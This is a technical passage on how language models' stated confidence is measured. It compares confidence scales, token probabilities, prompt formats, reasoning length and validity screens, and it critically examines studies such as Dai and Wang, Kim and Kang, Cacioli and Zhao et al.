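Most testers ask for confidence as a number from 0 to 100. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) tried other scales on six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They used 1,000 questions from MMLU, 1,319 grade-school mathematics problems from GSM8K and 817 questions from TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions.

On the usual scale, the models used only 15 to 28 of the 101 possible values, and each model's three most common values made up 78% to 92% of its replies. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a confidence of 100 on 68% of the questions and answered only 79% of those correctly.

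To compare scales, Dai and Wang converted every reply to a value between 0 and 1. They measured discrimination with meta-d′, which comes from signal detection theory. The tester picks a cut-off and finds the share of right answers with confidence above it, $H$, and the share of wrong answers above it, $F$. Then

$$\text{meta-}d' = \Phi^{-1}(H) - \Phi^{-1}(F)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve. Zero means no discrimination. Model B from the earlier sections stated 90% on 26 of its 30 right answers and on 2 of its 10 wrong ones, and 40% on the rest. With a cut-off between those two values, $H$ is 0.87, $F$ is 0.20 and meta-d′ is 1.95. These are the results for four of the models:

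| Model | 0–5 | 0–10 | 0–20 | 0–50 | 0–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 1.68 | 1.75 | 1.92 | 1.80 | 1.84 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.30 | 1.40 | 1.52 | 1.44 | 1.42 |
| LLaMA-4-Maverick | 1.41 | 1.55 | 1.73 | 1.60 | 1.65 |
| Qwen3-30B | 1.08 | 1.20 | 1.34 | 1.24 | 1.22 |

Dai and Wang found that all six models, and a seventh they added as a check, did best on the 0–20 scale and worst on the 0–5 scale. They recommend 0–20 as an alternative to the standard scale.

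The gain over the usual scale is small, however. If confidence were normally distributed with equal spread for right and wrong answers, GPT-5.2's AUROC would rise from about 0.90 to 0.91, and Qwen3-30B's from about 0.81 to 0.83. Part of the gain may also come from the cut-off, which Dai and Wang set at 0.9 and 0.95. Only a reply of 10 is above 0.9 on the 0–10 scale, but both 19 and 20 are on the 0–20 scale, so the measure divides the replies at a different point on each scale. With a cut-off of 0.9, even Model B would have a meta-d′ of zero, because none of its answers has a confidence above 90%.

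ECE also seemed better on the 0–20 scale, but mainly because of how the answers were binned. On MMLU, GPT-5.2's ECE fell from 0.082 to 0.054 with ten equal-width bins, but only from 0.051 to 0.048 with ten equal-count bins. LLaMA-4-Maverick's ECE improved by 0.033 with equal-width bins and by 0.003 with equal-count bins.

Raising the bottom of the scale had a larger effect. On a scale from 60 to 100, with 60 meaning no confidence, GPT-5.2's meta-d′ fell from 1.84 to 1.38 and Qwen3-30B's from 1.22 to 0.85. The models did not spread their replies over the new range, and the middle 90% of Qwen3-30B's replies covered only 3% of it. A reply of 95 on this scale converts to 87.5%, so a model that keeps writing 95 states a lower confidence.

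Tests with unusual ranges confirm that models choose round numbers partly out of habit. On a scale from 0 to 73, only 15 of the 74 available numbers are multiples of five, but they made up 77% of GPT-5.2's replies, compared with 94% on the usual scale. On a scale from 3 to 38, 9% to 21% of replies, depending on the model, were well outside the range. Testers who use an unusual scale to get fewer round numbers will therefore also get more unusable replies.

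### Roles in the prompt

Some prompts give the model a role. When Dai and Wang told GPT-5.2 to act as a calibrated forecaster, its discrimination hardly changed. Xu, Wen and colleagues found that other roles had larger effects on average confidence in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (2025). They told Llama-3-70B, Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o to answer science questions as an expert, a layperson or a randomly chosen person, and asked in a separate prompt how many of the questions such a person would get right. The models predicted higher scores for the expert and lower scores for the layperson, but their actual accuracy barely changed.

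A real expert would get more questions right, so a higher prediction is a reasonable answer to Xu and colleagues' question. It is an error only if someone treats it as the model's confidence in its own answers. In another experiment, they gave each model a gender, race and age and asked how many questions it could answer itself. Llama-3-70B and Claude 3 Sonnet became underconfident in every role, while GPT-4o's predictions stayed closer to its accuracy.

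### Comparing stated confidence with token probabilities

Whether verbalised confidence is better than token probabilities depends on how researchers measure both, because the probability of an answer depends on the text before it. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, tested five open models of roughly 7 to 9 billion parameters on four question sets, giving 20 combinations of 734 to 1,155 questions each. They kept each answer, its stated confidence and whether it was marked correct fixed, and computed the token probability of the same answer after different texts. They used the geometric mean of the probabilities of the answer's tokens to avoid penalising long answers.

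One text was the bare question. Another was the full prompt that had produced the answer, which asked for a best guess and the probability that it was correct. The averages over the 20 combinations were:

| Confidence signal | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Verbalised confidence | 0.433 | 0.702 |
| Token probability after the bare question | 0.309 | 0.568 |
| Token probability after the full prompt | 0.308 | 0.757 |

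Verbalised confidence has a higher AUROC than token probability when token probability is measured after the bare question, but a lower AUROC when token probability is measured after the full prompt. The answers and stated confidences are identical in both comparisons. The signal with the better AUROC changed in 8 of the 20 combinations, with confidence intervals supporting the difference both times. The comparison by ECE also reversed in 8 combinations.

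Token probability has almost the same ECE after the bare question and after the full prompt, but the errors are in opposite directions. The mean token probability was 0.15 after the bare question, below accuracy in 18 of the 20 combinations, and 0.73 after the full prompt, above accuracy in all 20. A threshold that works for the bare question would therefore be useless for the full prompt, and vice versa.

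Most of the change came from the instruction to give a short guess, not from the request for a probability. Adding only that instruction turned an average AUROC advantage of 0.15 for verbalised confidence into a disadvantage of 0.02. This is probably because a model often answers a bare question in a full sentence, so a one-word answer has a low probability even if the model would readily give it when asked to be brief.

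The marking rule can also change how token probability compares with stated confidence. On three of the question sets, Kim and Kang replaced a lenient rule with exact match, which lowered accuracy by about 11 percentage points. After the bare question, token probability was mostly below accuracy and stated confidence was above it, so the stricter rule brought accuracy closer to token probability and moved it further from stated confidence. The difference between the two signals' ECEs changed by 0.18. After the full prompt, both signals were above accuracy, and the difference changed by only 0.005.

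Some disagreements between earlier studies may come from such choices. The 25-to-60-point difference between stated and token-probability confidence mentioned in the first section may also depend partly on the text after which the researchers computed the probabilities. Kim and Kang found the same kind of shift in four larger open models, up to 72 billion parameters, but did not test closed models or models that reason before answering.

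### One question or many in a prompt

A tester with 40 questions can ask them one at a time or put several in a prompt. Xu and colleagues put ten questions in each prompt, following an experiment on people by the researchers Don Moore and Paul Healy. In a joint quiz, the model answered all ten and estimated how many it had got right. In a separate condition, one prompt asked only for the answers and another asked only how many of the ten the model could answer correctly. They also collected a confidence for each answer in the usual way. These are some of the results for GPT-4o:

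| Subject | Accuracy | ECE, confidence for each answer | ECE, joint quiz | ECE, total asked separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-school biology | 95% | 2.9% | 4.8% | 6.1% |
| College physics | 67–71% | 25.3% | 18.0% | 17.0% |
| Expert physics | 41–43% | 43.4% | 32.2% | 21.1% |
| Expert chemistry | 35–39% | 48.5% | 30.6% | 16.1% |

On the hard questions, ECE was lowest when the model predicted a total without answering. On high-school biology, where almost all the answers were right, it was lowest when the model gave a confidence for each answer. The drawback of asking separately was clearer in other models. On college biology, where accuracy was near 90%, it raised ECE from 1.4% to 17.1% for Llama-3-70B and from 4.2% to 17.1% for Claude 3 Sonnet.

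This pattern suggests that asking separately mainly lowers confidence. Gemma-2-9B's results on expert physics support this. It got about a third of the questions right, and its mean confidence was 99% for individual answers, 93% in the joint quiz and 72% when asked separately. Lowering confidence improves calibration for an overconfident model but worsens it for an underconfident one. The drop does not show whether the model is more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones.

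The columns of the table also measure different things. When a model states a confidence for each of ten answers, the tester can compare each confidence with the mark for that answer, whereas a predicted total tests only the average. Models A and B each got 30 of 40 answers right, and each model's confidences add up to 30, so a total could not distinguish the two.

Overconfidence on some answers can cancel underconfidence on others in a total, as it can in the calibration gap. Some of the improvement from individual confidences to totals could therefore come from cancelled errors. Cancellation does not explain the result for Gemma-2-9B on expert physics, because the ECE of its individual confidences almost exactly equalled its calibration gap, so there was little error to cancel.

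The joint quiz and the separate condition are easier to compare, since both use totals. For GPT-4o on expert physics, removing the answers from the prediction prompt lowered ECE from 32.2% to 21.1%. Xu and colleagues suggest that producing answers interferes with judging them, but say the mechanism is unclear. The task also differs between the two conditions, because a model that has already answered estimates how many questions it *got* right, while one that hasn't must predict how many it *can* get right.

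Totals are noisy as well. If a model has a 75% chance of getting each of ten independent questions right, the number it gets right has a standard deviation of about 1.4, so even the best prediction will often be wrong by one or two. The expert physics questions gave only about 20 totals, so the ECE figures are less certain than you might expect from the number of questions. Xu and colleagues also report an impossible result on 100 SimpleQA questions, with an accuracy of 36%, a mean confidence of 25% and an ECE of 6%. ECE can't be smaller than the difference between accuracy and mean confidence, which is 11 points here.

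Asking for ten separate confidences in one prompt avoids the problems of asking for a total, but the confidences might influence each other. For example, the model might repeat its first number, or lower its confidence on an easy question that follows several hard ones. Xu and colleagues did not test this. They found no substantial difference when they shuffled the questions or put five in a prompt instead of ten, but in those checks the model was predicting totals.

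A tester can check for such influence by asking each question alone and again in prompts of ten, with a new random order each time. If questions influence each other, the model's confidence in the same answer to a question will depend on which other questions are in the prompt. The items in a prompt would then be related, like items from the same template, so the tester should treat each prompt as a cluster when computing standard errors. Asking one question per prompt avoids the problem but requires more calls to the model.

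### Reasoning before the number

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. Podolak and Verma (2025), in *Read Your Own Mind*, varied the length of this reasoning in DeepSeek R1-32B. They asked 270 questions and set a token budget for each. If the model stopped reasoning too soon, they added "Wait" and had it continue. When the budget ran out, they cut off the reasoning and the model gave its answer and confidence.

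Without reasoning, the model's stated confidence barely separated right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.56. With budgets of up to 500 tokens, AUROC rose to 0.80 and accuracy rose from 41% to 63%. Because the answers changed too, better discrimination might only reflect a different set of errors. The 126 factual questions give a cleaner comparison:

| Questions and reasoning | Accuracy | AUROC |
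|---|---|---|
| Factual, none | 51% | 0.66 |
| Factual, 200 tokens | 53% | 0.84 |
| Mathematical, none | 27% | 0.59 |
| Mathematical, 200 tokens | 56% | 0.73 |

On factual questions, 200 tokens of reasoning hardly changed accuracy but made stated confidence much more informative. Stated confidence then did almost as well as semantic entropy, a measure of how much the meaning varies among repeated answers. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.89 with ten answers per question.

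The model remained poorly calibrated despite its better discrimination. With reasoning, its mean confidence was about 95% on right answers and about 80% on wrong ones. With 63% of its answers right, its overall mean confidence was about 89%, so it was overconfident by roughly 26 points.

Podolak and Verma argue that the model has to write out alternative answers before stating its confidence, which then summarises how much those answers varied, because it has no internal estimate of its own reliability to report. To support this, they gave a second model only the first model's reasoning and had it predict the first model's answer and confidence. The second model's confidence was about as reliable as the first model's own.

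This shows that the written reasoning contains enough information to produce a similar confidence, but the first model may also have used another source. Its AUROC of 0.66 on factual questions without any reasoning suggests that it had at least a weak one. The model also normally reasons before answering, so removing the reasoning may disrupt more than its confidence. Whatever the explanation, results from a batch answered without reasoning are a poor guide to a model's confidence when it reasons.

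### Whose answer it is

A tester who uses a follow-up message to ask for a model's confidence usually leaves the answer in the model's own message. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, compared this with placing the same answer in the user's message. They used six open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. For each MMLU question, they presented each of the four options separately as the answer and asked the model for its confidence in it.

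Models stated higher confidence when the answer was in the model's turn. The difference averaged 18 points for percentages and 27 points for verbal labels from "very low" to "very high". For percentages, it ranged from 1.5 points for Llama 3.1 70B to 35 points for Qwen3-30B. GPT-5.2 also stated higher confidence, by 11 points for percentages and 22 for labels.

The four confidences for one question should add up to 100%, since exactly one option is correct. The average totals were much higher. Depending on how the researchers measured confidence, they ranged from 135% to 243% when the answers came from the user and from 198% to 315% when the answers were in the model's turn.

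Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues call this an ownership bias, but the models had not chosen most of these answers, because the researchers assigned every option to them. One prompt also asked how confident the model was in "your answer", while the other asked about "the answer", so the experiment measures the combined effect of placement and wording.

They recommend moving the model's answer into the user's message before asking for confidence. In the MMLU experiment, this lowered the ECE of percentages by 0.18 on average, but three-quarters of the answers were wrong by design, so lower confidence was likely to help. On questions without answer options, ECE fell by an average of between 0.06 and 0.15. If a model states 95% confidence on a batch and is right 95% of the time, lowering its confidence by 18 points would make it underconfident. A tester should therefore try the change on a marked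 batch before adopting it.

Kim and Kang ran experiments that help separate attribution from agreement. They placed various answers in the model's turn without naming an author and had the model add a probability. On questions the model had got wrong, it gave its own wrong answer only 4 points more confidence than another model's wrong answer, a much smaller difference than the average effect Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found. This suggests that where an answer appears and how the prompt refers to it may matter more than whether the model produced it, although the two experiments used different models and questions.

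In the same experiments, stated confidence depended on how an answer was written. TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, lists several acceptable forms of many answers. Confidence was 11 points higher for the main form than for the first listed alternative, although both were correct. It was only 6 points higher for the main form than for a plausible wrong answer from another model, and in 22% of pairs it was higher for the wrong answer. A tester who compares an answer in two positions should therefore copy it exactly, since a small change in its form could affect confidence more than whether it is correct.

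### Confidence and the decision to answer

A model's stated confidence may follow its commitment to an answer more closely than the answer's correctness. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, had a model answer a question and then state its confidence in a separate step. Later, the model saw its answer again and chose either to give it to a user or to abstain. The model had not been told about this choice when it stated its confidence.

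Kumaran tested four models without reasoning, including GPT-4o and Gemma 4 31B, on two sets of multiple-choice questions. Across the eight combinations, numerical confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.51 to 0.68, compared with 0.62 to 0.80 for calibrated token probabilities. But stated confidence predicted whether the model would later give the answer much better than it predicted whether the answer was right. The median difference in AUROC was 0.20 for numerical confidence and 0.13 for a scale of ten labelled levels, compared with 0.02 for token probabilities.

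A difference of this kind can also occur in a model whose confidence is about correctness. Suppose Model B later gives every answer it assigned 90% confidence and withholds the others. Its confidence then has an AUROC of 1 for predicting its decisions but 0.83 for predicting correctness, a difference of 0.17, even though Model B is close to calibrated.

Kumaran acknowledges this possibility and tests it by removing the part of stated confidence that token probabilities can predict. The remainder still predicted the later decision but predicted correctness barely better than chance. This suggests that stated confidence includes something other than evidence about the answer. However, the test relies on token probabilities capturing that evidence well, and they capture only part of it.

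The tendency also appeared in four reasoning models and on harder questions. Kumaran changed Gemma 4's internal activations along a direction associated with stated confidence, and this changed how often the model abstained. He concludes that stated confidence mainly reflects how ready the model is to commit to an answer. If so, a prompt that makes a model more or less willing to answer might also change its stated confidence without changing its accuracy, but the experiment did not test this.

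The scale mattered here too. When asked for a number, Gemma 4 stated 100 on more than 98% of the questions in one set, so Kumaran excluded those numbers from some analyses. When it chose from ten labelled levels instead, its confidence on the same questions varied enough to analyse.

### Recording and choosing the procedure

Kim and Kang turned their results into a checklist for comparisons of verbalised confidence with token probabilities. A report should give:

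- the prompt and settings that produced the answer
- confirmation that the token probability and the mark both refer to the model's own answer
- the full text before the answer when the tester computed its token probability, including chat formatting, and where the answer starts
- how the tester combined the probabilities of several tokens
- the marking rule and the answer format
- a measure of ranking, such as AUROC, alongside ECE
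- the method of computing ECE and its bins
- confidence intervals for the difference between the two signals on the same items
- the source and exact text of any answer the tester supplied.

A tester who uses only verbalised confidence can leave out the details of token probabilities. The other experiments are reasons to include the scale and what its endpoints mean, the number of questions per prompt, how much the model reasoned before answering, and whether the answer was in the model's turn or the user's.

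A tester can measure how much a change in procedure affects stated confidence without knowing any correct answers. The best way is to generate each answer once and ask for confidence in that same answer under both procedures. Any difference for an item then comes from the procedure or from random variation between replies. If the differences have a standard deviation of 10 points, 40 independent items give a standard error of 1.6 points and an 80% chance of detecting an average shift of 4.4 points. An effect as large as the average 18 points from moving the answer would be easy to detect. The tester still needs to know which answers are correct to find out whether the change improved calibration.

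A tester who tries several prompts and keeps the one with the lowest ECE should test it on held-out items, because part of its advantage will probably be luck.

The result of such a test depends on both the model and the procedure. GPT-4o's ECE on expert physics was 43%, 32% or 21%, depending on the procedure, with nearly the same accuracy each time. Testers can't use these figures to predict its ECE under a fourth procedure. They also can't assume that the effects of separate changes add up. The benefit of a 0–20 scale might disappear when a model reasons for longer, and moving the answer to the user's message might make little difference to a model that has already lowered its confidence for another reason. To find out how reliable a model's stated confidence is in a particular application, testers have to use that application's prompt, scale and reasoning settings.

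## Studies of near-constant confidence

In Kumaran's experiment, Gemma 4 stated a confidence of 100 on more than 98% of the questions in one set. Other researchers have found similarly constant confidence in many models. Near-constant confidence makes the usual scores harder to interpret, and a tester also has to work out whether the model could have given a more informative number.

### How common it is

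In *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, Cacioli (2026) put 524 TriviaQA questions to seven models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, after preregistering the hypotheses and thresholds. Each model received a short instruction to answer and then state its confidence from 0 to 100. On average, 91.7% of the stated confidences were 95% or higher. The share ranged from 72.4% to 96.8% across the models, and two of them, Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B, never stated a confidence below 50%.

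AUROC ranged from 0.53 to 0.68, so the few lower values did fall more often on wrong answers. But ties limit how high AUROC can go. Suppose a model is right on a share $a$ of its answers and states its top value on all but a share $s$ of them. At best, all the lower values fall on wrong answers, which gives

$$\text{AUROC} = 0.5+\frac{s}{2(1-a)}$$

as long as $s$ is no larger than the share of wrong answers. A model that is right 65% of the time and states its top value on 97% of its answers can't get above 0.54, however well it places the other 3%.

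Near-constant confidence can be informative when errors are rare. If a model is right 97% of the time and states lower confidence on exactly the 3% of questions it gets wrong, its AUROC is 1.

Cacioli tested compressed versions of small models with one numerical prompt and the temperature set to zero, so stated confidence might vary more under other settings. A second prompt offered ten labelled levels of confidence, but five of the seven models then answered fewer than 5% of the questions correctly. This may be because the prompt included an instruction to classify confidence in "the answer above" but no instruction to give an answer. The result is therefore weak evidence on whether labels would help.

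Larger models also use few confidence values. In *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026) had Qwen3-32B label movie reviews as positive or negative. The model used eight different confidence values across the dataset, and more than half of its replies were exactly 95%. On three other classification tasks with 2,210 to 8,604 items each, it used 11 or 12 values. The five most common values made up an average of 92% of its replies across the four tasks, and 96% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's. With reasoning turned on, these shares were still 89% and 90%.

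### Ties and accuracy-rejection curves

A user who wants fewer errors can reject the answers with the lowest confidence. If the model states only a few distinct confidence values, the user has few cut-offs to choose from. On the movie reviews, Merdjanovska and colleagues found that rejecting 24% of Qwen3-32B's answers left the rest 97.9% accurate. The next available cut-off rejected 40% and left the rest 98.7% accurate. A user who needed 98% accuracy would have to reject an extra 16% of the answers because the first cut-off fell 0.1 percentage points short.

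An accuracy-rejection curve plots the accuracy of the remaining answers against the share rejected. Researchers often summarise it by the area under it, and by convention they set accuracy to 100% when every answer has been rejected. Their software can fill in the curve between cut-offs with straight lines or with steps that hold accuracy constant until the next cut-off.

With a constant model, the two methods give very different results. Model A, which stated 75% on all 40 bridges and got 30 right, has no usable cut-off. Its curve has one point at 75% accuracy with nothing rejected, and the conventional one at 100%. A straight line between them implies that accuracy improves steadily as the user rejects more answers, although Model A gives no way to choose which to reject. The table compares it with Model B, which stated 90% on 28 items and 40% on the other 12:

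| Area under the curve | Straight lines | Steps | Random choice among tied answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.875 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Model B | 0.927 | 0.875 | 0.899 |

Model A scores as well with straight lines as Model B does with steps. A reader comparing figures from two papers that used different methods could conclude that the models were equally good.

Merdjanovska and colleagues found such reversals in real data. Agreement among four sampled answers, which can take only a few values, ranked first of five confidence signals with straight lines (0.808) and last with steps (0.683). The score for Qwen3-32B's verbalised confidence likewise fell from 0.758 to 0.713. The probability of the answer's label, which has almost no ties, scored 0.723 with both methods.

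They recommend steps. This is slightly too strict, because a user can also reject some of the tied answers at random, which is the assumption behind the last column of the table. Rejecting at random gives a result between the other two for Model B, and the same result as steps for a constant model.

Merdjanovska and colleagues also tried to recover finer values from the probabilities of the digits. When a model writes "95", it also assigns some probability to other digits in both positions, and weighting the digits by their probabilities gives an average such as 93.7. On the movie reviews, this produced 630 distinct values instead of eight, and reaching 98% accuracy required rejecting 28% of the answers instead of 40%. But average AUROC over the four tasks rose only from 0.661 to 0.670. The finer values made it easier to choose a cut-off but added little information about which answers were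 wrong. The method also works only where token probabilities are available.

### A screen for uninformative confidence

Before computing other scores, Cacioli recommends checking whether the stated confidence is informative enough to analyse. The screen borrows its approach from personality questionnaires, which include checks for people who give the same kind of answer whatever the question. It treats confidence of 50% or more as high and anything lower as low, and then takes these steps:

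1. Count the distinct values and the share of answers in each category. If there are fewer than three values, or more than 95% of the answers are in one category, the confidence is invalid and the screen stops.
2. Count the right and wrong answers with high and low confidence. If any of the four counts is below five, the data are insufficient.
3. Record the share of answers in the larger category, with a warning if it is 95% or more.
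4. Find the share of right answers with low confidence. If it is at least 50%, and the lower end of its Wilson interval is above 40%, the confidence is invalid.
5. Find the share of wrong answers with high confidence. If it is at least 95%, and the lower end of its interval is above 90%, the confidence is invalid.
6. Check whether low confidence is more common on right answers than on wrong ones. If the difference is above 5 percentage points and its interval excludes zero, the confidence is invalid.
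7. Report the correlation between confidence and correctness, which doesn't affect the classification.

A result counts as indeterminate if it crosses a threshold but its interval is too wide to confirm the crossing. All seven small models were invalid on the numerical scale, and the classifications were the same when Cacioli split the questions into random halves.

The thresholds come from an earlier study, *Before You Interpret the Profile* (2026), in which Cacioli had 20 other models decide whether to keep or withdraw each of their answers. Cacioli flagged four of the models as invalid. Any threshold for wrong answers between 93% and 97% flagged the same four, but Cacioli describes the thresholds as specific to that sample and in need of replication. That study didn't need a cutoff at 50% because keeping or withdrawing an answer is already a choice between two options.

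On a percentage scale, the cut can reject good confidence values. The calibrated model in the earlier example, with five levels from 55% to 95%, would fail the first step because it never states less than 50%. On an easy batch, every answer from a calibrated model may be at least 50% likely to be right, so the model could pass only by understating its confidence on some answers.

Model B would also fail, despite its AUROC of 0.83, because it uses only two confidence values. Without that rule, the screen would classify its data as insufficient, since only two wrong answers have high confidence and only four right answers have low confidence. If a model gave high confidence to every right answer and low confidence to every wrong one, two of its counts would be zero, so it could not pass at any batch size.

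The screen can also pass confidence that carries no information about correctness. In Cacioli's simulations, a policy that kept a random 80% of answers passed as valid. Checking the correlation in the last step should reveal this problem.

These problems don't overturn the finding for the seven small models, because neither their share of confidences at 95% or above nor their low AUROC depends on the cut at 50%. But for a batch of 40, a list of the stated values with the number of right and wrong answers at each would be more useful than the screen's result, because it would distinguish Model B's two informative values from a random policy's uninformative ones.

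### The Qwen2.5 audit

In the comparison described earlier, Ghosh and colleagues found a lower ECE for verbalised confidence (0.037) than for sampling agreement (0.070) on 842 questions, using 15 bins. But the confidence their models stated was also nearly constant, so the low ECE needs closer examination.

They tested five Qwen2.5 models with up to 7 billion parameters on six sets of 500 questions. Three sets tested factual knowledge and three tested mathematics. They asked for confidence in three formats:

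- a whole number from 0 to 100
- one of five labels, from certain to no idea
- a choice between answering and passing, with 1 point for a right answer, −2 for a wrong one and 0 for a pass

In the first format, 13,121 of the 15,000 replies stated a confidence of 90 or above. In the third format, answering gains points on average only if the chance of being right is above two-thirds, so a model with 90% confidence should always answer. Yet the models declined to answer 26.8% of the questions for which they had stated 90 or more.

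The three formats barely agreed. The rank correlation was 0.13 between numbers and labels, −0.07 between numbers and choices, and 0.25 between labels and choices. Ghosh and colleagues had set 0.60 in advance as the minimum for treating the formats as measures of the same thing. Ties among the stated numbers explain part of the disagreement, since a nearly constant number can't correlate strongly with anything, but they don't explain why the models declined to answer questions on which they had just stated high confidence.

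The low ECE came from the labels. Ghosh and colleagues first gave each label a value equal to the accuracy of the answers that received it. They recognised that this was circular and instead gave each label a fixed probability, chosen without using the marks. They then calibrated these probabilities separately for each combination of model and question set, by a method they don't describe. The 0.037 is therefore the ECE of labels converted twice, into probabilities that no user would have seen. The models were right on only 28% of the 842 questions. If their raw numbers on these questions were as high as on the rest, the ECE of those numbers would have been at least 0.5.

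Part of the labels' resolution of 0.032, which was half that of agreement, probably comes from differences in accuracy between combinations. There is evidence of this in the audit, where the rank correlation between verbalised confidence and the probes was 0.09 before calibration and 0.83 afterwards. Ghosh and colleagues attribute the higher figure mostly to differences in difficulty between combinations.

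To see how large this effect can be, suppose that half of the questions come from combinations with 10% accuracy and half from combinations with 46%. A forecaster who stated one constant for each combination would have a resolution of 0.18² = 0.032, the same as the labels, without distinguishing between questions within a combination. Differences in accuracy between combinations would also contribute to agreement's resolution. If they contributed equally to both signals, agreement's advantage within a single combination would be more than the reported factor of two.

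The choice of questions may also have favored verbalised confidence. Ghosh and colleagues excluded label data with fewer than three distinct values, and the 842 questions came from only ten of the 30 combinations. The exclusion removed the 7-billion-parameter base model entirely, because it used almost only the two extreme labels. Like Cacioli's first step, this rule doesn't check whether two values are informative.

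This comparison also used a cutoff of 50%. On 86 questions, calibrated verbalised confidence was below 0.5 and agreement was above it, while the reverse happened on only nine. Ghosh and colleagues attribute this imbalance largely to the cutoff rather than to underconfidence, because calibrated verbalised confidence never rose above 0.5 in nine of the ten combinations. The average difference between the two signals was close to zero.

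### When the same number is the right answer

If a model has the same chance of being right on every item, it should state the same confidence every time, because varying the number would not improve its expected score under a proper scoring rule. Testers who build batches of similar questions try to make them equally hard, so low discrimination may partly result from the test's design.

A constant confidence still has to match the model's accuracy. Five of the seven small models in Cacioli's study were 59% to 76% accurate on the numerical prompt. Stating 95% or more almost every time would have been overconfident even if every question had been equally hard for them.

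A tester can check whether a model could have given more informative confidence by looking for another signal that predicts its errors. For example, the tester can measure agreement among ten repeated answers and compute its AUROC using the same correctness marks. Other possible signals are token probabilities, where they are available, and a probe, if the tester has access to the model's activations. If any of these separates right answers from wrong ones and verbalised confidence doesn't, the model could have reported something more informative than a constant.

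Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, provides this comparison for Gemma 3 4B, which was at the top of its confidence range on 97.7% of 1,000 trivia questions but right on only 57.2%:

| Signal | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Verbalised confidence | 0.554 |
| Spread of the first token's probabilities | 0.701 |
| Probe on the last layer | 0.805 |
| Best of six probes | 0.837 |

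So the model's near-constant confidence missed information that was available from its token probabilities and activations.

Cacioli also gives an AUROC of 0.999 for ten repeated samples, but this is based on how many of the samples were correct, which requires the answer key. A user could only count how many samples agree, and all ten can agree on a wrong answer. The high figure shows how much the questions varied in difficulty. On 2,000 other trivia questions, the model got all ten samples right on 963 and all ten wrong on 729. With questions this unequal, the model could clearly have done better than stating the same confidence every time.

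A probe's success on mixed trivia may not carry over to a batch of similar questions. Ghosh and colleagues trained probes to predict whether a model's sampled answers would disagree. A simple classifier that used only the words of the question did at least as well as the probe, at the first layer where the probe worked, in nine of 11 combinations of models and factual question sets. Such a probe may be recognising subjects the model knows little about. That would help little with 40 questions that share a template and differ only in the name of a bridge, so the comparison has to use questions like those in the batch.

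It also takes more than a few dozen questions. For a signal with no information and no ties, the standard error of AUROC is

$$\sqrt{\frac{n_R+n_W+1}{12\,n_R n_W}}$$

where $n_R$ and $n_W$ are the numbers of right and wrong answers. With 30 right and 10 wrong, this is 0.11, so only an AUROC above about 0.71 is clearly better than chance. With 300 right and 100 wrong, anything above 0.57 is. If none of the signals predicts the errors on a large batch, a constant at the base rate is a reasonable report, although a signal that nobody tried might still have worked.

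### Comparing a model with a constant forecast

A tester can also ask whether the model's stated confidence is more useful than ignoring it and always stating the base rate. Because the benchmark $a(1-a)$ uses the marks of the same batch, a fairer constant is the accuracy on a separate batch of $m$ marked questions of the same kind. Its expected Brier score is

$$a(1-a)\left(1+\frac{1}{m}\right)$$

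If a model answers 75% of questions correctly, always stating the accuracy measured on a separate batch of 40 questions gives an expected Brier score of 0.192, compared with 0.1875 if the true accuracy were known. A small batch is therefore enough to set a benchmark that is hard to beat.

The tester then subtracts one squared error from the other for each item and averages the differences. If the constant from the separate batch were 75%, Model B's Brier score would be better by 0.0725, with a 95% interval from about 0.01 to 0.135. The interval only just excludes zero, so 40 items are barely enough to show that even a model with an AUROC of 0.83 beats the constant.

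If a batch mixes several kinds of question, each kind needs its own constant. In the Qwen2.5 audit, stating 28% confidence on all 842 questions would have given a Brier score of 0.202. The calibrated labels scored 0.171 (15% better), and agreement scored 0.147 (28% better). But stating the accuracy of each combination would also have beaten the single constant, so these figures don't show that the labels were useful within any one combination.

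### Causes inside the model

Two studies have examined models' internal activity to find the cause of their high confidence. In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) searched for circuits, small groups of connected components that together produce a behaviour. They had Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B answer questions from three sets and then state their confidence in a separate step.

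To find the components that raise confidence, researchers took confidently wrong answers, replaced each with the true answer, and left the rest of the prompt unchanged. They measured the model's preference for writing high numbers over low ones. On some questions, the replacement sharply reduced this preference, and the researchers traced which components caused the change.

Most of the effect came from a small part of each model. The 3,000 most important connections, out of more than 500,000, reproduced over 70% of the effect. Removing them eliminated 74% to 79% of the preference for high numbers on the two question sets where Zhao and colleagues tested this. The same components were important on all three question sets, so this preference doesn't seem to depend on the questions' subject.

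The components did not respond to whether the answer was true. In Qwen2.5-3B, substituting the true answer lowered the preference by 8.5 units, a plausible wrong answer by 7.7, and an unrelated phrase of similar length by 8.7. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the circuit raises confidence in whatever the model has answered, which fits Kumaran's view that stated confidence reflects commitment. However, they had selected questions where substitution caused a large drop, so the finding may not apply to other wrong answers.

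They then weakened these components while the model stated its confidence. For Llama-3.2-3B on PopQA, a set of factual questions, the results were:

| Change | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.570 | 0.495 |
| Partly reducing the components' effect | 0.063 | 0.146 |
| Replacing their activity with a fixed average | 0.018 | 0.161 |

The last change has the lowest ECE but a worse Brier score than the milder one, which suggests it removed some useful variation as well as overconfidence. If the model answers about 20% of these questions correctly, always stating 20% would also give a Brier score of 0.16. Zhao and colleagues don't report AUROC, so we can't rule out that the near-perfect ECE comes from the model stating a new constant confidence close to the base rate. A standard statistical correction, fitted to the stated confidences and marks for half of the answers, gave an ECE of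 0.008 on the other half without changing the model.

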